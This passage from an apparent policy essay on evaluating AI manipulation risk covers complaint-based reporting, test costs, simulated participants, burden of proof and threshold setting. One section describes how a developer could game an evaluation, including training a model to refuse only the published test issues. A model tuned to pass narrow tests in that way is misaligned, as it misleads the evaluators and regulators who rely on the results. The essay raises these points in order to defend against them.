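Complaints are still useful for finding cells that nobody thought to list. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes that people affected by an AI system report their experiences, and that evaluators look for patterns across the reports. The proposal is based on VAERS, the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. According to the paper, there was no known public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use. Neither complaints nor graded conversations show what users would have believed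 without the model, so a developer should use them to choose topics for a new experiment.

### The cost of testing many cells

A test with 13,000 people would be smaller than some that researchers have already run. Hackenburg and colleagues had more than 42,000 participants, and Chen and colleagues had more than 19,000. At an assumed $5 per participant, 13,000 people would cost $65,000 and the two-stage test about $28,000, which a leading AI company could easily afford.

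Time is a more serious problem, since companies release models often and a retest delays the decision. Small groups are also hard to recruit at any price. A company could use a language model to simulate participants for the first screen, but *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) warns that simulations can reproduce a minority group's average answer while removing the disagreement within it. Checking the simulation requires real members, and the paper says thirty are too few to support a strong claim either way. Simulated participants are therefore least reliable for the subgroups that are hardest to recruit. A low screening score should not exempt a high-severity cell from a test with real people.

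### How a developer could game the rule

A developer who wants to pass can merge a dangerous cell with several harmless ones, choose unusually persuasive material for the comparison condition, or leave out the country where the model does best. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that classification schemes in general are vulnerable to this kind of strategic behaviour.

Fixing the rule in advance removes some of these options. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that the European Code requires developers to define tiers beforehand, because they then cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release decision. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends publishing a study's plan before running it, known as preregistration, and reporting results separately for different groups. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests in which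 evaluators explain how overall and subgroup results relate and how they weighted them. Under the Code, developers must give the EU's AI Office all the evaluation results relevant to understanding a risk, but the public may get only a summary, so outsiders might still see only the average.

The burden of proof also affects whether a developer benefits from running a weak test. Suppose a test has only 20 people per condition in each cell and raises an alarm only when an effect is significantly above 10 pp. Even with a lenient one-sided test at the 5% level and no correction, it would miss a true effect of 15 pp about 75% of the time, so running a small experiment would help a developer pass. If the developer instead had to show that the upper bound on the effect was below 10 pp, a small experiment would usually lead to a fail. Requiring proof of safety therefore rewards developers for testing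 properly, which is a good reason to prefer it for the most severe cells despite its false alarms.

Publishing the exact issues would let a developer train a model to refuse requests about only those issues. An outside evaluator could reduce this risk by drawing some of the issues at random from a long published list after the developer has finished the model.

### False precision

Critics could fairly say that limits such as 5 pp or 10 pp look scientific but rest on guesses about harm. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their proposal. They call their cyberattack inputs illustrative, and the estimate they use for worldwide cybercrime damage ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a numerical limit, though they identified what evidence is missing by trying to set one.

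Vague wording still leaves guesswork, because the people who interpret "substantially" must decide how large a change counts. It is better to check whether the decision depends on the exact number. In the manipulation results for strengthened beliefs, finance fails and policy passes at any limit between about 1.8 and 3.6, even after allowing for sampling error, so the case for treating the two domains differently does not depend on setting the limit at exactly 3.

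Where the exact number does matter, a developer can set two limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives an example from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. An AI developer could release a model normally if every cell's upper bound is below 5 percentage points, withhold it if any cell is clearly above 15, and otherwise add safeguards and retest.
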